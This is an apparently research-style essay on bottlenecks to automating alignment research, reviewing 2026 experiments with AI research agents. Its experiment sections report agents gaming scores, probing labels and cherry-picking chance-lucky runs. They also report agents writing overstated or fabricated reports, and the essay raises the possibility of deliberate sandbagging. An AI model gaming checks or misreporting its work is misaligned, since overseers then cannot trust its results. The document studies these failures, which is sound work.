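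Forecasters also disagree about ρ. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers a value of −0.2 for labor and computing power in AI research. Even at that mild value, an unlimited supply of AI researchers would make software progress only about 30 times faster if computing power stayed fixed.

### Jones's model of research

In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, the economist Benjamin Jones (2025) applies this approach to research in general. He asks how fast a research team could go if it spent a fixed budget as well as possible. The answer depends on the share of tasks that AI can do, how productive AI is at them, and ρ, which Jones writes as θ. Because the team can choose how to spend its budget, it moves people and money to the tasks AI can't do.

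For the value of ρ, Jones relies on his earlier study with Mohammad Ahmadpoor, which found that ρ was negative in all of the hundreds of scientific and technical fields it covered, with a median of about −1. Because that study measured differences among people rather than machines, Jones also checks informally whether progress explodes when one important task becomes vastly easier. Inverting a single large matrix for a statistical analysis would take him a lifetime by hand and takes a computer a minute, but economics has not sped up by anything like that factor.

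Suppose machines now account for a third of research spending, ρ is −1, and AI becomes infinitely productive at every task it can do. The model then limits the gain to

(2/3 × share of today's human tasks still left to people)^(−2)

The share of tasks AI can do matters more than how well it does them. If AI automates 25% of human tasks, research can go at most 4 times as fast. A tenfold gain requires automating about half, however well AI does them, and automating 90% raises the limit to 225 times. Making machines infinitely good at only the tasks they already do would slightly more than double the pace.

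The limit of 225 is so high because the whole budget moves to the last tenth of the human tasks. Those tasks used to receive a fifteenth of the money, so at today's wages the team would need 15 times as many people who can do them. If it couldn't hire any more of them, the limit would be 15. Wentworth argues that money can't reliably buy people who are good at choosing problems or finding new concepts, so this is a serious problem for alignment if those are the last tasks.

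Jones expects the gains to differ greatly between fields. Extremely capable AI could multiply progress enormously in fields where nearly all of the work is thinking, such as pure mathematics or software design, but the gain may be modest in fields that rely heavily on physical experiments, such as drug development. Alignment research has no clinical trials, so its bottlenecks are more likely to be computing time and judgment.

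### The tasks in alignment research

To apply these formulas to alignment, one has to divide the research into tasks. The table gives one possible division.

| Task | Example | What AI systems contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the problem | Deciding whether flattery or deception deserves the next year | Options for people to choose from |
| Forming concepts | Defining deception precisely enough to test for it | Suggestions for people to judge |
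| Designing experiments | Planning a safety test that a model won't recognize as a test | Good designs when a score shows what works, weaker ones otherwise |
| Coding | Writing the program that gives the test | Nearly all of the work |
| Running experiments | Watching a training run and restarting it after a fault | Monitoring and repairs, but no faster chips |
| Interpreting results | Deciding whether a model has become more honest or better at hiding | Fast analysis, less reliable conclusions |
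| Convincing others | Persuading a skeptical colleague that the result is right | Drafts, figures and extra checks |
| Putting a fix into use | Adding the fix to the training of a widely used model | Engineering, with people giving approval |

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, 2026) helps explain the pattern by distinguishing crisp tasks, where experts reliably agree on what counts as success, from fuzzy ones, where reasonable experts may disagree. Writing code for an experiment is crisp, whereas deciding what a paper's results imply is fuzzy. Alignment research has more fuzzy tasks than capabilities research because no score directly shows whether a very powerful model is trustworthy. Researchers have to test weaker models or give honesty tests, then judge what the results mean for the model they care about.

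Even crisp tasks contain fuzzy decisions. An AI system that searches another model for bad behavior has to decide what to look for and how to read an ambiguous exchange. Bowkis and colleagues also imagine a coding agent that gives a file a name such as "scheming_test.py", which reveals to the model under test that it is being tested. A human researcher probably wouldn't make that mistake. So an AI system can do nearly all the coding and still leave a few decisions that somebody needs to get right.

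The boundary between human and AI work will probably move. Bowkis and colleagues sketch two stages. In the early stage, AI agents improve scores on measures people chose, while people set directions and judge the evidence as a whole. In the later stage, agents invent the measures and even whole approaches, and people act more like a funding agency, reviewing proposals and allocating resources.

### Three projects compared

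Africa (2026), in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, divides the work into four kinds: carrying out specified experiments, open-ended technical work, formalization (turning a vague worry into a precise question) and strategic judgment. In March, Africa expected AI to carry out nearly all specified experiments within a year, but only to double the speed of formalization over the next 18 months. People could ask AI for twenty possible definitions, but would still have to recognize the right one. Slower progress on formalization matters because three of the five research programs Africa discusses said they had not yet found the right precise questions.

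Projects differ greatly in their mix of these kinds of work. Suppose a team wants to reduce a model's flattery and already has a reliable test for it. AI agents can propose changes to the training, try them and compare the scores. Chen and colleagues had agents tackle ten known failures this way.

Another team wants to know how a model represents its persona, the character it adopts with users. AI can train a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into simpler features, if somebody specifies the settings. Working out what each feature represents is more open-ended. The team also has to decide what a persona is, for instance a cluster of internal states or a pattern the model keeps returning to.

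A third team is trying to define what it means for one AI model to align its successor, in terms precise enough to write down as a procedure, and almost all of this work is formalization.

The next table shows how AI might change three such projects if each originally took 100 days. All the figures are assumptions that illustrate the arithmetic.

| Task | Training fix, days before → after | Persona project, days before → after | Theoretical question, days before → after |
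|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the problem | 2 → 2 | 5 → 5 | 10 → 10 |
| Forming concepts | 0 | 16 → 8 | 60 → 30 |
| Designing experiments | 14 → 1 | 10 → 5 | 0 |
| Coding | 45 → 1 | 35 → 1 | 4 → 1 |
| Running experiments | 20 → 10 | 10 → 5 | 0 |
| Interpreting results | 9 → 1 | 14 → 7 | 6 → 3 |
| Convincing others | 4 → 4 | 10 → 10 | 20 → 20 |
| Putting a fix into use | 6 → 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100 → 25 | 100 → 41 | 100 → 64 |
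| Speedup | 4 times | 2.4 times | 1.6 times |

Faster coding would no longer help much. If AI wrote all the code for the persona project instantly, the project would take 40 days instead of 41. Halving the time needed to convince others would save five days.

Calendar time also differs from a researcher's own working time. In the training fix, AI agents and computers could do everything except choose the problem, convince others and put the fix into use. Those tasks take 12 days, so one researcher could oversee about eight fixes in 100 days. The researcher studying the theoretical question is busy for nearly all of the 64 days and can't take on another project. A company that counted only training fixes could conclude that AI had made its staff eight times as productive, which would greatly overestimate the gain for its theorists.

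### Evidence on the remaining share

Replacing the assumed days with measured ones would require recording how alignment researchers spend their time. Owen (2024) interviewed eight researchers and engineers for *Automation of AI R&D* and recommended measuring this for AI research. Six of the eight said that planning and forming hypotheses were extremely important, though their descriptions suggested that these tasks took little separate time. All eight described engineering and debugging as slow, and expected them to be easier for AI than forming hypotheses or analyzing results.

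The researchers' forecasts for the next five years varied widely. Two expected AI agents to implement and run experiments from descriptions in ordinary language, which could automate at least half of their current work. Another called a productivity gain of 20 to 50% an extremely optimistic upper bound. The optimists were closer about coding, since Claude was writing almost all of the code for Anthropic's alignment team 16 months later. But by Amdahl's law, automating half of a researcher's work can at most double the pace if nothing else changes.

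One interviewee doubted that handing over the coding is useful in truly new research, because writing the program makes a researcher notice each decision, which helps later when something goes wrong. If so, some of the time saved on coding could go to extra work interpreting the results.

In the interviews that Forethought published in 2025, the five researchers thought that 900 times as much mental labor might make AI progress between 2 and 20 times as fast. By Amdahl's law, this means that roughly 5% to 50% of the work would not speed up. Most named the time needed to run experiments as the main obstacle. Alignment projects that need fewer large experiments might have less of this delay, but more delay from fuzzy tasks.

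In June 2026, Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* proposed a more systematic list of tasks. O\*NET is a database that describes the tasks in about 1,000 American occupations, but its entries for computer researchers are too vague to show what AI can do. Epoch AI divided the work of a leading AI company into six categories and more than sixty tasks, such as monitoring a training run. It split a task whenever AI might automate the parts at very different times. It rated each task from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement. A 3 means AI does large pieces under close direction, and a 4 means it does most of the task from a general request while a person supervises.

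Such a list would make it harder to mistake progress in coding for progress in research. But the number of automated tasks isn't enough to calculate a speedup. Suppose AI reached a rating of 5 on 54 of 60 tasks, and the other six took up a quarter of researchers' time. AI would have automated 90% of the tasks, but research could go at most four times as fast. Epoch AI also describes its ratings as subjective. The list covers AI research generally, so an alignment version would need its own tasks and weights.

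Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, proposes measuring the share of decisions that are new to the AI system, in the sense that it can't predict what the person wants. This share, ν, plays the role of 1 − f in Amdahl's law. People also spend time checking output, correcting errors and dividing up the work, so

human effort = (ν + checking + correcting + dividing) × size of the task

A task twice as large then needs twice as much human effort, however good the AI is. In one of Liang's simulations, 30% of decisions are new, and a person spends 0.84 units of effort per decision with an ordinary agent and 0.36 with a much more capable one. Of that 0.36, 0.30 goes into telling the agent what to do about the new decisions. A better agent can't reduce that part unless fewer decisions are new to it.

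Liang acknowledges that the simulations follow from the model's assumptions and don't test them. The evidence from real work mostly comes from AI tools of early to mid-2025. The model also treats each decision as separate, but one good instruction can settle many later decisions. Liang thinks the model is most likely to fail if AI systems learn during a task. If the share of new decisions fell steadily as the work went on, a task ten times as long would need much less than ten times the human effort.

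### Ways around a bottleneck

All these calculations start from a list of tasks that people do now, and AI may change the list. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2025) model production as a series of steps that firms group into tasks and jobs. A firm can save money by giving each worker a narrower job, but then it has to coordinate more workers. When AI takes over some steps, the best grouping can change. A research team might similarly have one person choose problems for twenty projects instead of giving each project its own leader. Some tasks could also disappear, and Epoch AI points out that automated researchers may not need to write memos for one another if they can share their findings another way.

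Researchers can also shift to work that AI has made easier. According to the people Forethought interviewed, the main constraint on a small experiment is often the time it takes to write the code. If AI nearly eliminated that time, a company could run many more small experiments and fewer large ones. This works only if the results also hold for larger models. One researcher gave the example of training a language model on people's ratings of its answers, which worked on GPT-3 and GPT-4 but may not have improved the earlier GPT-1 and GPT-2. A small model may also be incapable of the kind of deception that alignment researchers want to study.

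Some hard tasks may be unnecessary. A team could test 700 changes to a model's training and keep those that reduce flattery, without understanding why the model flatters people. Liang accepts that human effort doesn't have to grow with the size of the task when people can state the goal completely and a machine can check the result. Africa reports the view that brute force can partly replace intuition in machine-learning experiments. The training fix in the table already relies on this, since it includes no time for forming concepts.

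The most important objection is that the bottleneck could soon matter much less, because each new model shrinks the share of work left to people. If AI does its part 100 times as fast, cutting that share from 20% to 10% raises the speedup from 4.8 to 9.2, and cutting it to 1% raises the speedup to 50. If Tadepalli's figure of 60% of the remaining work automated per doubling of the time horizon held for alignment research, two doublings would reduce a 20% share to 3.2% and raise the speedup to 24. At the rate Tadepalli uses, that would take less than nine months.

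Better models may not shrink every part of the remainder, though. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, a position paper, argues that the main obstacles to automated alignment research are structural and that progress depends on building institutional capacity. It rejects the idea that alignment research will automatically speed up as AI becomes more capable, and so also rejects the forecast that most alignment work will happen in a critical 6 to 12 months. For example, if a company takes six weeks to approve a change to its main model, a smarter AI researcher doesn't shorten the wait unless the company also changes how it makes decisions.

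### The tasks left until last

Shortcuts are riskier in alignment than in capabilities research, where a bad shortcut usually shows up in benchmark scores. An alignment team's scores can keep improving even if the team skips the work of deciding what to measure. Chen and colleagues caution that their agents' fixes might damage untested abilities, and that the gains might not survive extensive further training on other tasks.

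The tasks that AI automates last could therefore be the ones that alignment depends on most. A researcher may spend only five days in a hundred on choosing the problem, but the other 95 are wasted if the choice is bad. One of Owen's interviewees made the same point about AI research, saying that a project on an unimportant topic stays unimportant. A task's share of research time shows how much time AI could save by automating it, but not how much damage a mistake in that task would do.

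More of one kind of work may also be a poor substitute for another in alignment research. According to Jones, ρ is zero or below wherever failure at one critical step ruins the whole effort. This is probably true of judging whether a powerful model is safe to release. A thousand well-run tests can't make up for a wrong definition of deception that they all use. Bowkis and colleagues add that somebody has to combine the results into an overall judgment, which becomes harder as AI produces more studies with shared assumptions. Speeding up the easy tasks could therefore create more work on this hard one.

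Carlsmith hopes that automated experiments will help automate conceptual research, but a reader of the essay replied that even ordinary science depends on conceptual work. The reader had looked up how quickly the brain reabsorbs various chemical messengers and found very different figures. More measurements won't resolve such a disagreement until somebody works out what each study was measuring. AI may learn to do that too, but for a safety plan to work, this has to happen before the company builds a system it can't control.

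The order of automation matters because the same AI systems speed up the capabilities research that makes alignment urgent. Carlsmith thinks it very possible that capabilities research is inherently easier to automate than alignment research. Suppose AI does most of both kinds of research 100 times as fast, but leaves people 5% of the work on capabilities and 20% of the work on alignment. In one year, a company would make about 17 years' worth of progress toward more powerful systems and less than five years' worth toward aligning them.

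## What automated researchers have achieved in experiments

In 2026, several groups gave AI agents research problems to solve largely on their own, and four of the experiments compared the results with human work. The agents easily beat people in two experiments from Anthropic, but fell well short of human work in one from Epoch AI and another led by researchers at Princeton University. Claude Opus 4.8 outscored 28 safety researchers in one of the Anthropic experiments, but in one of the other two it wrote two papers that experts firmly rejected.

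### Training a strong model with a weak teacher

Weak-to-strong supervision is the problem of training a capable model when only a less capable one is there to mark its answers. People would face the same problem with AI systems smarter than themselves. Wen and colleagues gave the problem to nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents. A small language model compared pairs of chat answers and guessed which one people would prefer, making many mistakes. The agents had to use these unreliable labels to train a model eight times as large. Their score was

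performance gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

Here "teacher" is the small model's accuracy, "student" is the large model's accuracy after training on the small model's labels, and "ceiling" is the large model's accuracy after training on correct labels. For example, the score is 0.75 if the teacher is 60%, the student is 75% and the ceiling is 80%.

Two of the study's researchers first spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and their best score was 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, using 800 agent-hours and about $18,000 for computing and for running Claude. At $150 an hour, the rate Anthropic paid researchers in its next study, $18,000 buys 120 hours of human work, close to the 112 hours that two people work in seven eight-hour days. The agents therefore scored about four times as high for a similar sum, not counting what the two researchers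 spent on computing.

But the authors were tuning known methods, while the agents were free to invent their own. One agent method kept only the training examples whose labels were consistent with which examples the large model treated as similar, and it scored 0.75. Several approaches worked even though the authors had expected them to fail. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) suggests that trying many ideas might therefore make up for a lack of research taste.

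The agents also had more help than "autonomous" implies. They started with working code for the earlier methods, and the researchers gave each agent a different, deliberately vague direction, such as reweighting the training data. A second team of nine, without assigned directions, soon settled on similar ideas and scored almost three times the human result, or a little under 0.7. If one team of each kind is a fair comparison, a few sentences of human advice raised the final score by nearly 0.3. Agents did worse with more detailed instructions, whether these were a fixed sequence of steps they had to follow or a list of specific ideas that Claude had written in advance.

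The best method also worked on two kinds of task the agents had not used to develop it, scoring 0.94 on math and 0.47 on coding. The second-best scored 0.75 on math but made the model worse at coding. Wen and colleagues then adapted one of the leading methods to Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training systems. The method improved the result by half a point, which could easily be chance. They suspect they drew out the model's preferences too crudely, and they tested only one method in this setting.

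Some agents raised their scores without solving the problem. On math questions, one noticed that the most common answer was usually right and told the model to choose it, ignoring the teacher. On coding questions, agents ran the programs to see which ones worked. Some worked out correct labels by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score rose. The authors had not foreseen these tricks and disqualified the entries they caught. Because the agents could submit as often as they liked, the 0.97 probably also partly reflects luck from picking the best of many attempts. The transfer scores are better evidence that the best method works.

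### Ten failures and 28 researchers

Anthropic's second experiment, in August 2026, was the one that gave 28 researchers up to eight hours each. Chen, Wen and Kirchner describe it in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (the report's original title). Claude Opus 4.8 agents tried to correct ten kinds of bad behavior in small open models, including deception, flattery, invented facts and leaks of private information. Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours, after four others had surveyed the literature. Each attempt trained a model for about 30 minutes on a single chip.

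Three to five benchmarks measured each failure. On each benchmark, the agents' score was the share of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result that their method closed:

share closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

Chen and colleagues combined these shares with a geometric mean, which for three benchmarks is the cube root of the shares' product. Closing 40%, 50% and 80% of the gap gives 54%. Closing 80% on two benchmarks and none on the third gives zero, so an agent couldn't succeed by improving only on the easiest benchmarks.

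The ten best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. All ten also helped on a benchmark the agents never saw and worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. Chen and colleagues rejected methods that clearly damaged a model's general abilities, but their check could miss a drop of around 11 percentage points. All ten methods also left the models somewhat worse at following instructions.

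The human researchers had worked on AI safety for two and a half years on average, and each had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. They ran no experiments themselves. Each described on a web form how to train the model and on what data, and Chen and colleagues carried out the plan. The 30 ideas covered seven of the ten failures. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. On three of the seven, no human idea both improved the score and passed the check on general abilities. If the researchers had been able to test their methods once, they might have noticed the loss of general abilities and fixed it.

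The most striking result was on deception, where the agents closed 85% of the gap, averaged over several runs, while six researchers' proposals closed 20% on average. This compares the best of many AI attempts with a typical human one. Anthropic also states in its announcement that Claude's best method did 20% better than the best human proposal. If that 20% is relative, the best human proposal closed about 70% of the gap, and the agents' lead over it was fairly small.

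The agents' cost advantage was much larger. Running one agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher. Five agents working for the full 48 hours would cost $960, less than the $1,200 for one researcher's eight hours. The $4 rate excludes the cost of the chips used to train the small models.

Chen and colleagues also tested whether people could help by choosing where to start. They gave 30 teams of agents one human idea each and let another 30 choose for themselves, and the two groups did about equally well. On one failure, they gave the five agents in a team five different human ideas. The team tried more varied methods at first, but this variety disappeared after about 20 attempts, and the final result was no better. The Claude model was newer than the one in the earlier experiment, so it may have needed less direction. But all the teams had read the same literature, so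 even the unguided ones built on human ideas. On flattery, 98% of the agents' methods used one published technique.

People also chose the benchmarks, and their choice mattered a great deal. When one team worked on a single test for prompt injection (hidden instructions that hijack a model), its best method closed 71% of the gap on that test. The same method closed only 2% of the gap on one related test and made the model worse on another. Without people who knew to combine several measures, the agents would have produced a convincing score while barely improving safety.

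The method has also worked on a much larger model. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours choosing training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model, and closed 65% of the gap in an automated safety audit. The released version, which had Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72%. Sonnet 5 was directly trying to improve the audit results, so the comparison may favor it. The result is still a better sign for practical use than the half-point gain in the earlier experiment.

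### Inventing a training method

A method that improves a small model's benchmark score may be a new combination of known techniques. Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) examined whether AI could make a discovery comparable to one in a recent paper. The target was a training method by Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026). When a model learns to solve coding problems by trial and error, it usually receives feedback only on whether each attempt succeeded. The new method also uses feedback such as error messages, so the model can learn why an attempt failed.

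Owen and Bye asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, which had not seen the paper, for a new method that would beat a strong existing one. Each model had 3,000 hours of chip time and no internet access. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain. It also slowed training, and at equal training time the figure fell to 15%. This improvement seems to have come from copying older techniques. Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and wrote reports that overstated their results.

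Newer models did better, but the paper was probably in their training data. GPT-6 Astra scored highest by partly rebuilding the human method, apparently from memory. Fable 5.1 started implementing the same method but stopped after several bad results. In a separate trial, Owen and Bye gave Fable 5 the paper, and it still fell short of the original score. The models therefore had trouble making a good idea work as well as coming up with one.

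The human standard is very high. Eleven researchers wrote the paper, and Owen and Bye chose it because the method worked. Many groups try to invent a better training method, fail, and publish nothing. A median researcher with 3,000 hours of chip time might also have ended up close to zero. Sol's 15% is therefore a share of one successful project's gain and shouldn't be read as 15% of a researcher.

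### Answering an open question

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) went further in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* by removing the score. They gave agents the main questions from two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public. Each paper's authors then graded the agents' work as they would a conference submission. One question was about the structure of the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables of data is receiving data unlike what it learned from.

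Each Claude Opus 4.8 agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on running the model, and chips for experiments. Each agent could search the web and send drafts to several AI reviewing tools. The researchers fixed a software fault, extended the deadline by a day, and at the end asked for clearer writing, but they gave no advice on the research questions.

The agents handled the engineering well. They ran hundreds of experiments and repaired faulty rented machines without help. This surprised the team's collaborators, since nine of the eleven who answered had predicted that the agents would get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. But the original authors gave the agents' persona paper 2 out of 6 and their other paper 1, both clear rejections.

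The agents began with sensible ideas, much like those the human authors had tried first, but dropped them too quickly. The persona agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The agent working on tables tried six approaches and rejected them all within 14 hours, based mostly on small artificial tests. It used the remaining 110 hours or so to argue that no approach of this kind could work. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called this "a huge leap", since the failure of a few methods is weak evidence that all the others would fail. Both agents finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

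The AI reviewers pointed out many of the weaknesses that the human experts later found, and the agents' own reviewing system never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, when they needed to start again with a better experiment. Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second project with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software. Sol had the opposite budget problem, spending all $3,000 in just over two days, but its paper had most of the same faults.

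Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the work, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. Several of the study's leaders also openly doubt that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. These biases could have lowered the scores a little, but probably not enough to get good papers rejected. The time limit is a bigger problem for converting the results into a headcount, because the original authors had worked on their papers for months and nobody tested what a median researcher would have written in six days.

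### Scores, quick feedback and framing

The table compares what the agents had to beat with what people gave them.

| Experiment | Human standard | What people supplied | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | Two authors tuning known methods for seven days | The problem, a score for every attempt, a direction for each agent | 0.97 against 0.23 |
| Chen and colleagues | Untested ideas from 28 safety researchers | Several benchmarks per failure and half-hour trials | Agents ahead on all seven failures compared |
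| Owen and Bye | A successful method by 11 researchers | A goal, a score and a strong method to beat | 15% of the human gain from Sol, no improvement from Fable 5 |
| Kirgis and colleagues | Two conference papers that took months | A research question | Two rejections |

Agents do well when a score quickly shows which attempt was better. Suppose one idea in fifty works. A team that can test 150 ideas has a 95% chance of finding at least one that works, while a team that can test only ten has an 18% chance. The first team doesn't need good judgment, because it can use the score to choose. But having 150 ideas doesn't help if no test can identify the ones that work.

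However, a score isn't enough by itself, since the agents failed at Epoch AI's task even though it had one. They were trying to improve a method that was already strong, so there were fewer easy gains, and some of the differences they measured were no larger than chance would produce. Chen and colleagues deliberately chose models with plenty of room for improvement, so Anthropic's agents may have done so well partly because nobody had spent much effort on those small models.

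In the Princeton-led experiment, the agents received a question but had to work out what would count as a good answer. They needed to choose data that would make a fair test and decide whether a failed experiment had disproved the idea or had just been too small to tell. The agents learned from the AI reviews that a draft was weak, but not which new experiment would make it stronger. A human researcher makes these judgments many times in a project, even after somebody else has chosen the topic.

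Later experiments mostly fit this pattern. Prime Intellect had agents without internet access compete to train a small language model faster. Newer models such as Claude Fable 5 chose experiments better and were more careful with noisy results, but no run produced a fundamentally new method. Radar Digital's *FrontierML* (2026) describes a test with 25 machine-learning problems in which agents have 12 hours and must design their own experiments and measures. All five models tested fell below the target.

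In the largest trial, 35 laboratories ran 936 agents for twelve weeks on research topics set by people. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) reports that the agents reliably checked results when they could run the code, but had few new ideas. In the first laboratory, 20 of 62 agents publicly corrected their own claims before publication, which is more encouraging than the overstated reports in Epoch AI's test.

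The strongest public models have also fallen short on ordinary research work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested AI on tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, including planning research projects. The best models earned 65% of the marks on average. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that neither of these newer models met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

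### From winning a contest to a headcount

In Anthropic's second experiment, a team of five agents outperformed all 28 researchers recruited by Chen and colleagues. This shows that the team was better at the task than the best of those researchers, but it doesn't show how many of them, working together, would have done equally well. The team therefore can't be counted as worth 28 researchers on this evidence, because 28 is just the number of people recruited. If Chen and colleagues had recruited 280 people and the agents had still won, the same reasoning would make the same agents worth 280 researchers.

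The agents also never faced all 28 people at once. With 30 ideas spread over seven failures, they had to beat the best of about four ideas each time, and they had roughly 150 scored attempts to do it. Suppose an AI attempt were exactly as good as a human idea on average, with the same spread and no connection between attempts. The chance that the best of the 154 came from the AI would be

150 / 154 ≈ 97%

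and the agents would win all seven contests about 82% of the time. A clean sweep is therefore what one would expect from a system no better than the researchers at having ideas.

If the scores follow a bell curve, the best of 150 attempts lies about 2.6 standard deviations above the average attempt, and the best of four lies about one standard deviation above. The agents could therefore win about half of the contests even if their average attempt were roughly one and a half standard deviations worse than the average human idea. These figures are only a guide to how much the number of attempts matters, because real attempts aren't independent. The agents learned from each result and kept returning to similar methods.

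The victory still matters, because a company that wants less deceptive models cares about finding the best method, and 150 cheap attempts are an advantage if the score is sound. Chen and colleagues don't treat the result as a direct comparison, because the people couldn't revise their ideas. They propose that people build the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people refine what the agents find. They also warn that researchers at leading AI companies, with more time and better incentives, might have produced stronger ideas than their 28.

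Picking the top score from so many attempts can also overstate the gain. Chen and colleagues tested four of the deception methods in an open-ended audit, and the top-ranked method did no better than a mid-ranked one. Much of the agents' later progress on the benchmarks may therefore have done little for safety.

Counting the agents' hours is no more reliable than counting the people they beat. In another run, twelve agents spent a week reducing ten failures at once in a 72-billion-parameter model. They found their best method 80 hours before the end, and none of their 112 later attempts improved on it. The headcount formula would still count those last 80 hours in full, as 960 agent-hours, or nearly half a working year for one person.

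A fair estimate of how many human researchers the agents are equivalent to would require a different experiment. Researchers would work in teams of one, two, four and eight, with the same chips, half-hour trials and scores as the agents. The experimenter would then find the team size whose best method matched the agents' best method on a new benchmark. If that size were four, the agents would be equivalent to four such researchers at improving a score over that period, though they might still be unable to replace even one at deciding what the score should measure.

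## Work that must be checked before it counts

The agents in Anthropic's experiments had benchmarks to score their methods. Most research has no such score, so somebody has to check it before others can rely on it. An experiment with a serious bug saves nobody any work, and its result wastes the work of anyone who believes it and builds on it. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026), a proposal for making AI research reports easier to check, warns that made-up results can enter search engines such as Google Scholar, appear in summaries and end up cited as fact.

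Such mistakes are more dangerous in alignment. Carlsmith points out that if a false result leads a company to train a worse model, the training run fails and the company tries again. But the company may not discover a critical flaw in the evidence that a powerful model is safe until after it has released the model, and it may not get another try.

### Error, overstatement and misdirection

Some AI research is wrong because of an ordinary error, such as a bug that mixes up two sets of data. In other cases, the agent claims to have done more than it did. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) defines an overclaim, regardless of motive, as a statement that the agent's own records contradict, such as a claim to have read a file it never opened.

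An AI system could also mislead people deliberately, by hiding flaws or holding back its best work to pursue its own goal. Carlsmith compares this to an employee hiding bugs from a manager whose code review catches only innocent ones. A company that suspects such behavior needs much stricter checks. The calculations below assume that the agents are not doing this.

### How review limits the gain

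Suppose a company has ten people who review small pieces of AI research, and each works 2,000 hours a year. A review takes two hours, half of the items are sound, and each sound item saves a researcher eight hours. The reviewers get through 10,000 items a year and accept 5,000, which save 40,000 hours, or 20 researcher-years. The reviewers could have spent that year doing research themselves, so the net gain is 10 researcher-years. In general,

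net gain = R × (p × v / t − 1)

where R is the number of reviewers, p is the share of items that are sound, v is the hours saved by each sound item, and t is the hours needed for each review.

The number of copies doesn't appear in the formula. One copy working around the clock at ten times human speed would finish an eight-hour item every 48 minutes, or about 11,000 a year, which is more than the ten people can review. A thousand copies would produce 11 million items without adding anything to the gain, because review would be a bottleneck task under Amdahl's law.

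| Change to the example | Gain before reviewers' time | Net gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 researcher-years | 10 researcher-years |
| Three-quarters of items are sound | 30 | 20 |
| Each review takes one hour | 40 | 30 |
| Both improvements | 60 | 50 |
| Only a quarter of items are sound | 10 | 0 |

Larger projects could make better use of reviewers. If an expert needs three days to review a project that would take a researcher 500 hours, the company gains as long as about one project in twenty is sound. But agents fail more often on large projects. Kirgis and colleagues found that grading a paper in depth takes an expert days, and both papers in their main experiment were clear rejections.

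The example also assumes that reviewers never accept unsound work. If they accepted one in ten unsound items, 500 would get through each year. If each of those wasted 80 hours of colleagues' time, the loss would be 40,000 hours, as much as all the sound items saved.

### How often people accept AI work

The clearest evidence on acceptance comes from software. SWE-bench Verified uses automated tests to check whether an AI system has fixed real problems from open-source projects. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), Parker Whitfill and three colleagues asked four maintainers of such projects to review 296 AI-written changes, most of which had passed the tests. The maintainers weren't told who had written each change. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that their projects had accepted years before, and approved only 68%.

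After adjusting for this strictness, METR estimated that maintainers would reject about half of the AI changes that passed the tests. Some were badly written, some broke other code, and some didn't fix the problem. Without the adjustment, maintainers accepted between a third and a half of the changes. At those rates, the company in the example would gain between 3 and 10 researcher-years from its ten reviewers.

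The agents had only one attempt, whereas a human programmer would usually revise a change after criticism. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and current models probably do better. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) advises against using the benchmark because its problems have leaked into training data. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise*, some automated tests also check for one particular solution and reject other good ones, though METR found a wrongly rejected fix for only 1 of the 27 problems it checked.

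A count of accepted items can also leave out the human work that went into them. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), a study of speed improvements written by coding agents, cites earlier findings that projects accept most changes written with Claude Code, but that people revise nearly half of them first. If half of the sound items in the example needed two more hours of a reviewer's time, the net gain would fall from 10 researcher-years to 6.

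### How far to trust an agent's report

Research papers are harder to check than code. In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked ten scientists, most from US national laboratories, for 15 unpublished ideas for extending existing papers. The scientists also specified what a good follow-up paper would have to show. Nine AI agents then tried every problem, with the original data and code and no time limit.

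None of the 135 papers met all the conditions, and 114 failed an honesty check, usually because they described work that the agent had never done or gave numbers that didn't match its records. The newest models did much better. GPT-6 Astra passed the honesty check on 11 of its 15 papers, GPT-5.6 Sol on 6 and Claude Opus 5.5 on 4, while the other six agents failed every time. However, GPT-6 Astra was the judge, so it graded its own papers.

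In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) had a model from another company regrade 30 of the papers. This model ranked the companies' agents in the same order but passed twice as many papers. The pass rate therefore depends heavily on the judge, as would any headcount based on it.

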